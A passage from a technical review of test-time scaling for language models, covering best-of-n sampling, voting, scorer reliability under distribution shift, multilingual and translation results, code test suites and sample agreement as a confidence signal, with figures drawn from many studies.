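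*Geometric Reasoning in the Embedding Space* (Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues, 2025) reports a related result for a different kind of neural network, trained to locate the points of a hidden figure by repeatedly refining its estimates. The training problems needed an average of 2.9 dependent steps and the test problems 7.0. With 15 rounds of refinement, the network solved 76.7% of the test problems completely. Ten restarts from random positions raised this to 80.9%, while 23 rounds in a single run raised it to 93.6%. Doing both gave 95.4%.

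A longer run does not always help a language model. In about 38% of the wrong answers to OMEGA's easiest problems, the model had reached the right answer and then switched to a wrong one, and the share was similar at higher levels. Separate samples may help more than a longer run with these mistakes, because a vote can recover the right answer if enough of the other samples keep it.

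## Why are the gains smaller in other languages and on unfamiliar facts?

A translated problem needs the same steps as the original, so if sampling helps less after translation, the language is the likely cause. Gains are often smaller outside English, though in some tests they are larger. When they are smaller, the model may rarely produce a good answer in that language, or the scorer may fail to recognise one. Few studies report the figures that would distinguish these causes. The explanation is simpler for facts missing from the training data, because every sample comes from a model that never learned them.

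### Competition mathematics in 55 languages

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning*, built a benchmark called MCLM. For its main part, GPT-4o translated 99 problems from MATH and all 30 from the 2024 AIME, a harder competition, so each appears in 55 languages. The rest consists of olympiad problems in up to 38 languages, written or translated by people.

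The study compared three ways of using extra computation. Best-of-n sampled up to eight solutions and returned the one that a reward model with 72 billion parameters rated highest. The second method used a similar reward model to choose among candidate continuations at each step of a solution. The third, budget forcing, lengthened a single attempt by adding "Wait" whenever the model stopped early.

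In the study's best-known result, budget forcing raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on the English AIME by 20 points when its limit rose from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens. The average gain in the other 54 languages was 1.6 points. The study's better-known figure of 1.94 points for other languages is an average over all 55, including English, according to the detailed results. These gains come from longer reasoning, not repeated sampling.

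Dutch gained 27 points and Catalan 23, while Czech, Latvian and Romanian each lost 20. On a 30-problem test, 20 points is six problems. The low average across languages is better evidence than the English figure because it is based on 1,620 answers, although all of them are to the same 30 problems.

The results for best-of-n are less one-sided. The table compares one greedy answer with the best of eight samples.

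| Test and model size | English | Average of 55 languages | Points gained (English, average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, 1.5 billion parameters | 20.0% → 36.7% | 16.4% → 20.1% | 17, 4 |
| AIME, 7 billion | 20.0% → 26.7% | 20.1% → 25.8% | 7, 6 |
| MATH, 1.5 billion | 67.7% → 76.8% | 46.0% → 56.3% | 9, 10 |
| MATH, 7 billion | 83.8% → 86.9% | 69.3% → 74.6% | 3, 5 |

English had a large advantage in only one of the four comparisons, the small model on the AIME. On MATH, the average gain across languages was slightly larger than the English gain, partly because English had less room to improve. As a share of headroom, English was still ahead there, by 28% to 19% for the small model and 19% to 17% for the larger one. (The paper's text gives the larger model 36.7% on the English AIME, but its detailed results give 26.7%.)

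Choosing among continuations at each step barely changed the small model's English and average scores on the AIME. At the largest budget, the English score was 23.3%, up from 20.0% for a greedy answer, and the average was 16.0%, down from 16.4%. Scores in some languages changed much more. Portuguese rose from 10.0% to 30.0%, while Arabic fell from 30.0% to 10.0%.

Son and colleagues also used Fleiss' kappa to measure whether the models solved the same problems in every language. Kappa is 1 when the results match perfectly across languages and about 0 when they match no more than they would by chance. They conclude that extra computation often reduces this consistency, but their best-of-n figures mostly show it increasing. With eight samples, kappa rose for both models on MATH (from 0.56 to 0.61 and from 0.61 to 0.67) and for the larger model on the AIME (from 0.51 to 0.57). It fell only for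 the small model on the AIME, from 0.68 to 0.63. The spread of scores between languages widened in three of the four cases, though.

### Telling a weak generator from a weak scorer

Son and colleagues suspect that their models produced too few good solutions outside English for the reward model to find. That is plausible, but they don't report coverage, which would test it. If accuracy is A₁ with one sample and Aₙ after choosing among n, and coverage is Cₙ, the scorer captures this share of the possible gain:

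(Aₙ − A₁) / (Cₙ − A₁).

The invented figures below show how this separates the two causes.

| Case | One sample | Coverage at 8 | Selected answer | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20% | 45% | 36% | 64% |
| Another language, weak generator | 16% | 22% | 20% | 67% |
| Another language, weak scorer | 16% | 41% | 20% | 16% |

The last two rows both show a gain of 4 points. A better scorer could add at most 2 more points in the first and 21 in the second. The comparison works well for the AIME, where the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so eight guesses rarely succeed. On multiple-choice questions, guessing would inflate coverage.

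*Best-of-L* (2025) measured coverage with eight samples on mathematics problems in several languages. Eight samples spread across languages covered more problems than eight in any single language, including English. A model can therefore solve some problems in one language that it misses in another.

### Coverage in 17 African languages

For many African languages, the generator is clearly the main limit. In *Crosslingual On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multilingual Reasoning*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 models on 250 school word problems in each of 17 languages. They made the models reason in the language of the question by supplying the first words of the reasoning. The table gives average coverage with 12 samples.

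| Model size | Up to 1,024 tokens per sample | Up to 4,096 tokens per sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 7.4% | 9.1% |
| 4 billion | 13.7% | 19.2% |
| 8 billion | 14.7% | 19.4% |

The paper concludes that larger models benefit more consistently from extra computation. The extra computation went into longer samples, and the number of samples stayed at 12. The two larger models gained about 5 points and the smallest gained less than 2, but the largest gained no more than the middle one.

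Even a perfect scorer could not have raised the largest model's average accuracy across languages above 19.4% with these samples. The model covered 69.2% of the problems in Swahili and 43.2% in Amharic, but only 3.6% (9 of 250) in Igbo.

The models could evidently do more mathematics than 12 samples showed in the languages where their coverage was low. Liu and colleagues trained each model to imitate a copy of itself that could also see the problem and its solution in English. After training on 500 problems, the largest model's average coverage rose to 23.6%. On PolyMath, a harder benchmark, the same method raised the 4-billion-parameter model's coverage of medium-difficulty problems by 32 points in Swahili and 33 in Telugu, and by less in Chinese and Spanish. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers changed average coverage on the African languages by at most 0.2 points,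 probably because the models produced too few correct attempts to learn from.

### Answers that run out of room

A model may also reason correctly but never state its answer in a form that the grading software can read. In the African-language study, coverage during training tended to rise and fall with the share of correctly formatted answers. The average correlation within a language was between 0.63 and 0.84, depending on the model.

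This can make sampling look ineffective in any language, including English. In *Nika at ImageCLEF 2026 Task on Multimodal Reasoning*, Baxevanakis and Yang (2026) gave models images of multiple-choice exam questions in 11 languages. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vote over eight samples was more accurate than one reasoned answer in ten of the languages, with gains from 0.4 points in Italian to 8.2 in Chinese. In English, accuracy fell from 38.0% to 30.0%, which Baxevanakis and Yang attribute largely to samples that never gave an answer letter.

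Their results for a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, support that explanation. Raising the limit from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens per sample increased the accuracy of an eight-sample vote from 56.2% to 73.5% in English and from 66.2% to 74.7% in Chinese. No other language gained more than 2.7 points. Doubling the number of samples to 16 then added only 0.15 points overall. A study that compares gains between languages therefore needs to report how many samples in each language had no usable answer.

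### Translation with best-of-n

The clearest example of a scorer making the result worse is in translation. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) drew up to 1,024 translations of each passage from Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The scorer, a small network, estimated quality from the source and the translation, without a human translation for comparison.

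The tests covered six pairs of high-resource languages, meaning languages with plenty of text to train on. Quality rose with n on several other automatic measures built on neural networks. Four bilingual people also rated 50 English–Japanese passages per model on a 100-point scale. Choosing the best of 1,024 translations raised the smallest model's average rating from 45.7 to 62.2 and the largest model's from 69.4 to 74.6. The human reference translations averaged 73.5.

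Measures that count words and characters shared with a human translation rose until n was about 16 to 32, then declined slightly. The raters saw only single translations and the best of 1,024, so we can't tell from their scores whether quality also peaked in between.

Icelandic was the one low-resource language in the study. As the number of samples grew, scores on the neural measures kept rising, but overlap with the human translation fell for every model except the largest. The selected translations often contained long stretches of Chinese. For one sentence about prison oversight, the single sample was garbled Icelandic, which the scorer rated 0.30. The best of 256 samples was partly Chinese and rated 0.41, and the best of 1,024 was almost entirely Chinese and rated 0.80.

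For quality to decline like this, the scorer must give higher scores to worse translations, because choosing at random would leave average quality unchanged however bad the samples were. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that one of these worse translations turns up. If one sample in 500 is mostly Chinese, the chance of getting at least one is 0.2% with a single sample and 87% with 1,024.

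The generator also matters, since the largest model avoided the decline with the same scorer. Translation has no clear line between right and wrong, which coverage requires. One could instead pick the sample closest to the human reference and compare it with the scorer's choice. If both were poor, a better scorer would not help much.

Newer work confirms the gains only for languages with plentiful training text. In *Ladders in Chaos*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) tested translation from English into Chinese, German, Russian, Dutch, Romanian and Arabic. Choosing the best of 30 samples from Qwen3-32B reduced the average score on MetricX-24, an automatic measure of translation errors, from 3.98 to 3.01. They did not test low-resource languages, partly because they wanted languages with reliable automatic measures and available human annotators.

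### Open-ended writing

On open-ended requests, repeated sampling sometimes helps more in other languages than in English. In *Test-Time Scaling with Repeated Sampling Improves Multilingual Text Generation*, Gupta and Srikumar (2025) drew up to 100 responses per prompt from six models. They selected a response using scores from a 2-billion-parameter reward model trained only on English preferences. Gemini 2.0 Flash then compared the selected response with a single sample from the model that produced it. The table shows the percentage of comparisons the selected response won minus the percentage it lost.

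| Model | English | Turkish | Hindi | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 9.6 | 58.3 | 46.2 | 35.7 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 10.4 | 65.0 | 41.5 | 26.4 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.2 | 29.1 | 22.3 | 27.0 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 32.1 | 57.0 | 1.5 | 18.6 |

With the first three models, selection helped more in each of the three other languages than in English. The pattern differed for Aya Expanse, which its developers designed for multilingual use. One likely reason for the large gains is that a model's responses vary more in quality in a language it knows less well, so the scorer's choice matters more. These figures compare each model with itself, so a large gain in Turkish doesn't mean the model's Turkish became as good as its English.

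The study also separates the scorer's effect from the generator's by changing only the scorer. On the Japanese version of a second prompt set, largely programming and mathematics, choosing Llama-3.3 70B's most predictable response according to a small language model gave a margin of −24.5. Choosing with the reward model gave +36.7. The generator was the same, so better responses were available but the first scorer did not select them. In English the margins were −5.2 and +11.6, so the choice of scorer mattered less. The automatic judge may share some of the reward model's preferences, in which case people would see a smaller improvement.

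### Questions that turn on a missing fact

A model that can't search for information must answer factual questions from its training and the prompt. Sampling again changes the wording and reasoning but adds no information. If the training data ended before an event happened, or never mentioned a fact, every sample is a guess.

Such guesses often agree, because a model learns which answers are typical. Suppose a model is asked where an obscure composer was born. If it has no information about the composer, it might answer Vienna in 50% of samples, Salzburg in 30% and Graz, the correct answer, in 10%. A vote over 25 samples would return Vienna about 87% of the time, Salzburg most of the rest and Graz almost never. Coverage would be 93%, but only because the model had guessed several likely cities. When asked who holds an office that changed hands after training, a model may name the previous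 holder in nearly every sample. A vote can still recover a fact that the model remembers unreliably when the wrong answers are scattered.

Few direct measurements exist. In the exam study, Baxevanakis and Yang suggest that voting removes varied reasoning errors in scientific subjects but can't supply missing knowledge in the weakest subjects. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Subject | Questions | One reasoned answer | Vote over 8 samples |
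|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 100 | 60.0% | 69.0% |
| Islamic Studies | 83 | 45.8% | 33.7% |
| Agriculture | 100 | 48.0% | 42.0% |
| Social | 100 | 39.0% | 49.0% |
| Psychology | 81 | 91.4% | 85.2% |

The results in Mathematics, Islamic Studies and Agriculture fit the explanation, but those in Social and Psychology do not. Voting helped in Social, even though it was one of the weakest subjects, and hurt in Psychology, even though the model already answered most questions correctly. Each set of questions is small, and the loss in Islamic Studies was ten questions.

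The earlier voting results on factual claims (AVERITEC) and graduate-level questions (SuperGPQA) are compatible with the explanation, but they don't separate it from other explanations either. A direct test would be to give the model each question with and without the relevant fact in the prompt. If the model answers correctly only with the fact, it lacked that knowledge, and voting without the fact should improve accuracy little or not at all on those questions.

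## What if the scorer is also out of its distribution?

Best-of-n depends on its scorer. A shift that makes questions unfamiliar to the language model may also make the answers unfamiliar to the scorer. If the scorer then ranks answers poorly, the extra samples add little. If it rates some wrong answers very highly, accuracy can fall as n grows. Few experiments directly vary how familiar the scorer is with the material, so much of the evidence comes from scorers that are weak for other reasons.

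### From chance to coverage

Best-of-n returns the sample that its scorer rates highest. Its accuracy equals coverage if the scorer is perfect, and single-sample accuracy if the ratings are random. A useful but imperfect scorer gives an accuracy between the two. If the scorer tends to rate wrong answers above right ones, best-of-n is less accurate than a single sample.

Accuracy is coverage multiplied by the share of covered questions on which the scorer picks a correct sample. A distribution shift can lower either factor. Drawing more samples raises coverage but also gives the scorer more wrong answers to reject.

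### How much a scorer adds

Many tasks, such as translating a passage or writing a headline, have better and worse answers instead of right and wrong ones. For these, Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, derive an approximation for the expected quality of the chosen answer:

expected quality ≈ μ + ρσc√(ln n).

Here μ is the average quality of a single sample, σ is the standard deviation of quality between samples, ρ is the correlation between the scorer's ratings and true quality, and c is a constant no greater than √2. The highest of n ratings is typically about c√(ln n) standard deviations above the average rating. If ratings and quality are linearly related, the expected quality of the answer with that rating is only ρ times as many standard deviations above average.

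Suppose σ is 10 points, c is 1 and n is 64, so that √(ln n) is about 2.04. Best-of-n then raises quality by about 12 points when ρ is 0.6 and 2 points when ρ is 0.1, but lowers it by about 2 points when ρ is −0.1. For an exactly normal distribution, c would be about 1.15 at this n, which makes each change slightly larger. Gains slow quickly as n grows, and doubling the gain from 64 samples would take 64⁴ samples, or about 17 million.

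The approximation assumes that samples are independent, that extreme quality values are rare, and that ρ is the same for good and bad answers. Zhang and He point out that the last assumption often fails, because the best answers differ only subtly and the scorer has seen few examples of such answers. The formula then overestimates the gain, since best-of-n chooses among the top-rated answers. The formula also doesn't suit questions with right and wrong answers. If half of the samples are correct, σ is 50 points, and the formula predicts that a perfect scorer with 64 samples would reach 152% accuracy.

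A shift can change σ as well as ρ. If unfamiliar requests raise σ from 10 points to 15 and lower ρ from 0.6 to 0.4, the gain stays at about 12 points.

To help choose an answer, a scorer's ratings must correlate with quality among answers to the same request. A scorer that has only learned which requests are easy can show a positive correlation overall and still be unable to rank the answers to any one request. Zhang and He tested scorers on personal writing tasks, such as producing a headline in a particular journalist's style, and measured quality by overlap with what the person had actually written. One scorer was trained on examples pooled from all users. When it rated titles for academic papers, its ratings correlated negatively with quality on 46% of requests, and choosing by them was no better than choosing at random.

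The same kind of scorer did worse than chance on headlines. With 30 candidates per request, random choice gave an average overlap of 0.376, the pooled scorer 0.316 and a perfect scorer 0.594. In another test, a general-purpose language model's ratings of headlines had a correlation of only 0.1 with quality. The paper gives two different figures for random choice on that task, so it is unclear whether the model did slightly better or slightly worse than chance, but such a low correlation should give little gain.

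In one experiment, Zhang and He trained a scorer on answers from one generator and then used it on answers from a version fine-tuned for each user. Best-of-n still helped, but less than it had with the original generator, which they attribute to the change in the answers being scored. The fine-tuned generator also performed much better without best-of-n, leaving less room for improvement, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from the scorer.

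### Why a large n finds overrated answers

Best-of-n can fail if the scorer makes rare but extreme mistakes, even when its ratings correlate highly with correctness overall. Suppose 30% of a model's samples are correct and the scorer rates them 0.80. Another 1% are wrong but rated 0.95, and the rest are wrong and rated 0.40. The correlation between rating and correctness is then 0.96, but best-of-n returns a wrong answer whenever the samples include one of the overrated answers, and the chance of that rises with n. The table also shows what happens if a distribution shift raises the share of overrated answers to 5%.

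| Samples | Coverage | Accuracy, 1% overrated | Accuracy, 5% overrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 76% | 73% | 64% |
| 10 | 97% | 88% | 59% |
| 100 | 100% | 37% | 1% |

With few samples, the scorer mostly separates right answers from ordinary wrong ones, which it does well. As the number of samples, n, grows, the top-scoring answer is more likely to be one the scorer has overrated. The best n is 10 when 1% of samples are overrated, but only 5 or 6 when 5% are. A developer who chose n using familiar questions could therefore be drawing too many samples after a shift. The largely Chinese "translations" into Icelandic were overrated answers.

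Some scorers give more inflated scores on unfamiliar problems. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) examined two scorers that estimate, partway through a solution, how likely the model is to finish with the right answer. They measured the actual chance by having the model complete each partial solution many times. Both scorers tended to overestimate it, and the errors were larger on AIME competition problems, which the paper classes as out-of-distribution, than on MATH-500. The AIME problems are also harder, so unfamiliarity may not be the only cause.

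Park and colleagues note that overestimation does not by itself harm best-of-n, because only the order of the ratings matters. Adding 0.2 to every rating does not change which answer is selected. Overestimation is harmful when it raises the ratings of wrong answers more than those of right answers to the same question, and an average error does not measure that difference.

Inflated ratings do cause trouble when software uses them to decide how many samples to draw. If each sample is correct with probability p, reaching coverage C takes about ln(1 − C)/ln(1 − p) samples. For 95% coverage, that is 59 samples at p = 5% but only 6 at p = 40%. If the scorer gives 40% when the true probability is 5%, the software would stop after 6 samples, with coverage of only 26%. Park and colleagues retrained the scorer's last layer to give a range, so the software could plan with a low estimate instead of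 an average one.

Ranges might also help with choosing answers. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) built a scorer that generates many possible ratings for each answer, so software can rank answers by a cautious figure such as the average minus the standard deviation. Suppose a right answer averages 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and an overrated one averages 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.25. Their cautious figures are 0.75 and 0.70, so the right answer ranks higher. The researchers report that cautious ranking improved the scorer's decisions. However, it can remove overrated answers only if their ratings vary more than those of good answers.

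Zhang and He found no benefit from using uncertainty when choosing an output, but estimating it during training helped because the scorer then gave less weight to examples it could not predict. On the headline task, this raised the overlap from 0.460 to 0.531 for scorers trained separately for each user.

### Scorers across fourteen subjects

Most research on scorers for reasoning has used mathematics, and not all of its conclusions hold in other subjects. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of scorer on MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question that covers 14 subjects, from law to engineering. Two scorers judged a solution as a whole, and two judged each step. In each pair, one scorer produced only a number, while the other wrote a critique before its verdict.

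All four scorers started from the same 14-billion-parameter model and were trained on questions from the same 14 subjects, with solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows accuracy on 2,063 other questions with 1, 4 and 16 samples.

| Way of choosing | Solutions by Llama-3.1-8B | Solutions by Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality vote | 50.3% → 54.2% → 57.5% | 65.9% → 69.5% → 72.0% |
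| Whole solution, number only | 50.3% → 61.7% → 64.9% | 65.9% → 72.1% → 72.2% |
| Each step, number only | 50.3% → 61.2% → 64.9% | 65.9% → 71.9% → 72.6% |
| Whole solution, with critique | 50.3% → 63.8% → 70.0% | 65.9% → 73.9% → 76.0% |
| Each step, with critique | 50.3% → 58.9% → 64.3% | 65.9% → 71.4% → 73.8% |
| Coverage | 50.3% → 71.6% → 85.9% | 65.9% → 81.8% → 90.2% |

Every scorer beat the vote, and judging the whole solution with a critique worked best. Sixteen random guesses among ten options would cover 81% of the questions, so much of the large gap between that scorer and coverage comes from lucky guesses that no scorer could be expected to select.

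The right-hand column tests shift more directly, because the scorers had not trained on the larger model's solutions. With 16 samples, the scorers that produced only a number beat the vote by about 7 points on the 8-billion-parameter model's solutions, but by less than 1 point on the larger model's. The lead of the critique-writing scorer that judged whole solutions fell from 12 points to 4. The leads may have shrunk partly because the solutions were unfamiliar. Another reason is that a stronger model makes subtler mistakes, which are harder for a 14-billion-parameter scorer to find.

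Lee and colleagues also tried the scorers trained on MMLU-Pro on three other tests, covering graduate-level science, medicine and law. In science, the scorer that wrote a critique of the whole solution was again the best. In medicine and law, both scorers that wrote critiques clearly beat the two that produced only a number. This is fairly good evidence that scorers which write out their reasoning do better on new material, although their training data from MMLU-Pro had already included some material from all three fields.

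The ranking was different in mathematics. Among the scorers that produced only a number, the one that judged each step beat the one that judged the whole solution. Humans had labelled the steps in the mathematics training data, but a language model had labelled those in the other subjects, probably less accurately. Lee and colleagues tested the effect of inaccurate labels by adding false ones to the mathematics data, and the step-judging scorer that produced only a number was very sensitive to them.

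Judging solutions step by step also works less well when they are long. If a scorer wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, a flawless 10-step solution passes 82% of the time, but a flawless 50-step solution passes only 36%. Step scorers also tend to reject solutions that contain a mistake and later correct it. Such solutions made up 15.3% of one mathematics test set.

The step-judging critic also faced a distribution shift of its own. To build its training data, Lee and colleagues kept only critiques that agreed with the labels on the steps they judged. Long solutions offered more chances to disagree, so the filter removed many of them, leaving mostly short ones for training. In subjects where the filter changed the typical length more, the critic improved less on the vote (a correlation of −0.63 across subjects). But when they relaxed the filter, the difference in length shrank by about a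 third and accuracy with 16 samples rose only from 64.3% to 64.8%. The length shift is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the weak results, unless most of the benefit would come from removing the remaining two thirds.

### Incomplete tests as scorers

When a model writes programs, a test suite can act as the scorer. It runs each program on a few inputs and accepts the programs that give the right outputs, so the model can generate programs until one passes. A wrong program can pass if it fails only on other inputs. For example, one task in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, is to return the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote a program that also cut off everything after the decimal point. It passed because the original tests used only whole numbers.

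Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how much this matters by letting models resample until a program passed the original tests of HumanEval or of MBPP, a similar benchmark, and then checking the program with much larger test suites. With enough attempts, weak models could match stronger ones on the original tests, but their passing programs failed the larger suites more often than those of stronger models. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts.

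The limit follows from a short calculation. If a model writes a correct program with probability p, and the tests accept every correct program and a share f of wrong ones, the first program to pass is correct with probability

p / [p + (1 − p)f].

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, Stroebl and colleagues estimate that f is 25%. They divide the tasks into an easy group (58% of the total), where p averages 87%, and a hard group, where it averages 13%. A program that passes the visible tests is then correct 96% of the time on easy tasks but only 37% of the time on hard ones. Resampling raises overall accuracy from 56% to at most 72%, although the model would eventually pass the visible tests on every task.

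The same calculation suggests that if a distribution shift lowered p from 87% to 13%, a passing program would be far less trustworthy, even if the tests stayed just as good. This is an inference, since Stroebl and colleagues did not choose their tasks for their distance from the training data. New kinds of program might also need tests that nobody has thought to write, which would raise f.

Extra attempts can even do more harm than good. Most easy tasks pass on the first attempt, so later attempts go mainly to hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the figures for Llama 3.1 8B imply that it is best to give up after two attempts. In the experiments, when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared.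 When wrong programs did less harm, some models benefited from many more attempts.

Later work with another kind of imperfect scorer was more encouraging. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 solutions to each problem and then check them. The model rewrote each solution in the style of a formal proof, looked for errors and gave a verdict. Each solution's rating was the average of up to 50 verdicts. When the top solutions had similar ratings but different answers, the model compared them in pairs.

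| Test | One sample | Vote over 200 | Best of 200 by self-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 1 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| MATH | 426 of 500 | 460 of 500 | 467 of 500 |
| LiveBench Math | 104 of 200 | 118 of 200 | 135 of 200 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 63 of 140 | 75 of 140 | 97 of 140 |

On one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 solutions gave the answer 1, and only one gave the correct answer, 601. A majority vote over this model's solutions would have chosen the wrong answer. Self-checking rated the correct solution at 98% and each of the 124 solutions that answered 1 at no higher than 36%.

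Among problems with at least one correct solution, the checker chose correctly more often as the number of solutions grew. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* attributes this to clear writing, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution that is also well argued and therefore easier to verify. A larger pool also contains more wrong answers that the checker overrates, but on these tests it helped more than it hurt.

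These results are compatible with the limit on code, because a fixed test suite gives the same wrong result for a program every time, whereas averaging many verdicts removes some of a checker's random errors. Averaging can't remove an error that the model makes in every verdict. Such errors seem more likely on unfamiliar material, where the same gaps in training affect both the solutions and the checks, but the study did not test this. The method also needs up to 10,000 verdicts per problem, and without the paired comparisons it scored 457 on MATH, slightly below the vote.

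### A robot that gained more on unfamiliar tasks

The clearest report of a scorer helping more after a shift comes from robotics. *RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025) adds a scorer to OpenVLA, a model that takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs a small movement of a robot arm. At each step, the system samples a few movements from OpenVLA and uses their average and spread to generate more candidates, typically 16 in all. A vote decides whether the gripper should be open or closed. The scorer, which has 7 billion parameters, then picks the movement to carry out. It learned from 20 million pairs of movements, where the better movement in each pair was the one closer to what a human demonstrator had done.

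| Setting | OpenVLA alone | With RoboMonkey | Gain | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks, in simulation | about 38.5% | 47.5% | 9 points | 15% |
| Unfamiliar tasks, on a real robot | 35% | 60% | 25 points | 38% |

The starting points are similar, so a lack of room to improve does not explain the smaller gain on familiar tasks. The unfamiliar tasks involved new instructions, objects and distractions. One was to lift a hammer, although the training data contained no hammers. Another was to put a banana into a yellow basket. OpenVLA on its own never managed this, apparently because it could not tell the two yellow objects apart.

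The experiment supports the claim that RoboMonkey helped on unfamiliar tasks, but not that it helped more on them than on familiar ones. Each method had 10 attempts at each of four unfamiliar tasks, and successes rose from 14 to 24 out of 40. The 95% interval for that gain runs from about 4 to 46 percentage points, which includes the 9-point gain on familiar tasks. The two settings also used different tasks, and one used a physical robot while the other used a simulator.

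The choice of scorer made a large difference. Kwok and colleagues also paired OpenVLA with V-GPS, an earlier scorer, and success fell to 30% on the unfamiliar tasks and also fell on the familiar ones. They conclude that their scorer is much less sensitive to distribution shift than OpenVLA. That is plausible, because recognising a good movement may be easier than producing one, but RoboMonkey also changes how the candidates are generated, so the scorer may not account for all of the improvement.

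The result carries over to language models only in part. A robot's movement can be nearly right, and the average of several movements is often sensible, but the average of two answers to a mathematics problem is not. The robot also takes a new picture after each movement, so it can correct a poor choice, whereas best-of-n on a written question chooses once, among finished answers. The closest equivalent for a language model is to choose among possible next steps while it writes a solution. When Son and colleagues tried this with a small model on competition problems in 55 languages, the average score hardly changed.

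## When the samples agree, is the answer right?

Agreement among samples is evidence that an answer is right, but it is often weak evidence on hard questions, where a model can make the same mistake in most of its samples. Agreement is more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. Conformal calibration can provide a guarantee about a model's answers, but only for questions and settings like those used in the calibration.

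### Using agreement as a score

If nine of ten samples give the same answer, agreement is 90%. Software can compare this figure with a threshold to decide whether to return the answer, draw more samples, pass the question to a stronger model or a person, or abstain (decline to answer). All of these uses assume that agreement is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

The usual test of that assumption is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 1 if every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and 0.5 if the score is no better than chance at telling them apart. Suppose three voted answers are right, with agreement of 100%, 90% and 60%, and two are wrong, with 80% and 50%. The right answer has the higher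 agreement in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 0.83.

AUROC doesn't measure how far to trust an answer that passes a threshold, because that also depends on how often the model is right. Suppose 60% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones pass. If the model answers 80% of questions correctly, 92% of the answers that pass are right. If a shift lowers the model's accuracy to 20% and nothing else changes, only 43% of the answers that pass are right, although AUROC is the same.

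### Strong agreement on wrong answers

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 people on a graduate course had drawn from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each run took 50 samples per question, on AIME problems and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. The rank correlation between agreement and the correctness of the voted answer was positive in every comparison but modest, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59.

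The largest model's samples agreed most often, but their agreement was the least reliable sign of a correct answer. At least 80% of its samples matched in 77% of the GPQA-Diamond results, and the voted answer was wrong in 48% of those. The mid-sized GPT-4.1 mini reached 80% agreement in 62% of its results on the same questions, and its vote was wrong in 36% of those. The two models' votes were about equally accurate overall (48% and 52%), so the larger model's extra agreement did not reflect extra knowledge. A smaller test of Anthropic's models showed a similar pattern. When at least 80% of samples agreed, Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong 36% of the time and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong 20% of the time.

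Some of the agreement on multiple-choice questions came from the order of the options. Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions and found that GPT-4.1 mini's vote went to the same content in every order for only 35% of them. Its accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, though the size of the drop is uncertain with only 48 questions.

Agreement worked better as a signal to stop sampling. A rule that stopped once the samples reached a consensus used an average of 19.8 samples per question instead of 50, with the same error rate. Passing low-agreement questions to a larger model worked less well. Accuracy was at most 36%, compared with 40% when GPT-4.1 mini was used for every question, because the largest model was no better on the questions it received.

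### Switching reasoning on and off in one model

Ding did not test models trained to reason at length before answering. Comparing such a model with an ordinary one wouldn't isolate the effect of reasoning, since the two usually also differ in training and size. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by using two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, that can each answer with or without a chain of reasoning using the same weights. Althoubi also tested four models from other families, and drew eight samples per problem from every model and mode on 1,171 problems, for a total of 74,944 samples.

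Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. For example, if three wrong samples give one answer and two give another, 4 of the 10 possible pairs match, so the chance is 40%. The table shows this chance for the Qwen3 models, averaged over problems with at least two wrong samples. It also shows the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were correct. Each cell lists the result without reasoning first, then with reasoning. AMC is a school mathematics competition.

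| Benchmark | Wrong answers match, 8B | Wrong answers match, 32B | Under half correct, 8B | Under half correct, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 37.9% → 50.9% | 29.7% → 48.7% | 11.4% → 3.4% | 11.8% → 3.0% |
| AIME | 14.1% → 26.3% | 9.6% → 19.3% | 79.8% → 17.0% | 78.7% → 13.9% |
| AMC | 21.8% → 25.3% | 16.3% → 59.4% | 30.5% → 6.0% | 31.4% → 4.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 65.0% → 77.1% | 60.9% → 74.4% | 47.0% → 33.9% | 38.8% → 27.3% |
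| MMLU-Pro | 60.1% → 74.8% | 59.0% → 77.1% | 21.4% → 15.0% | 18.6% → 11.4% |

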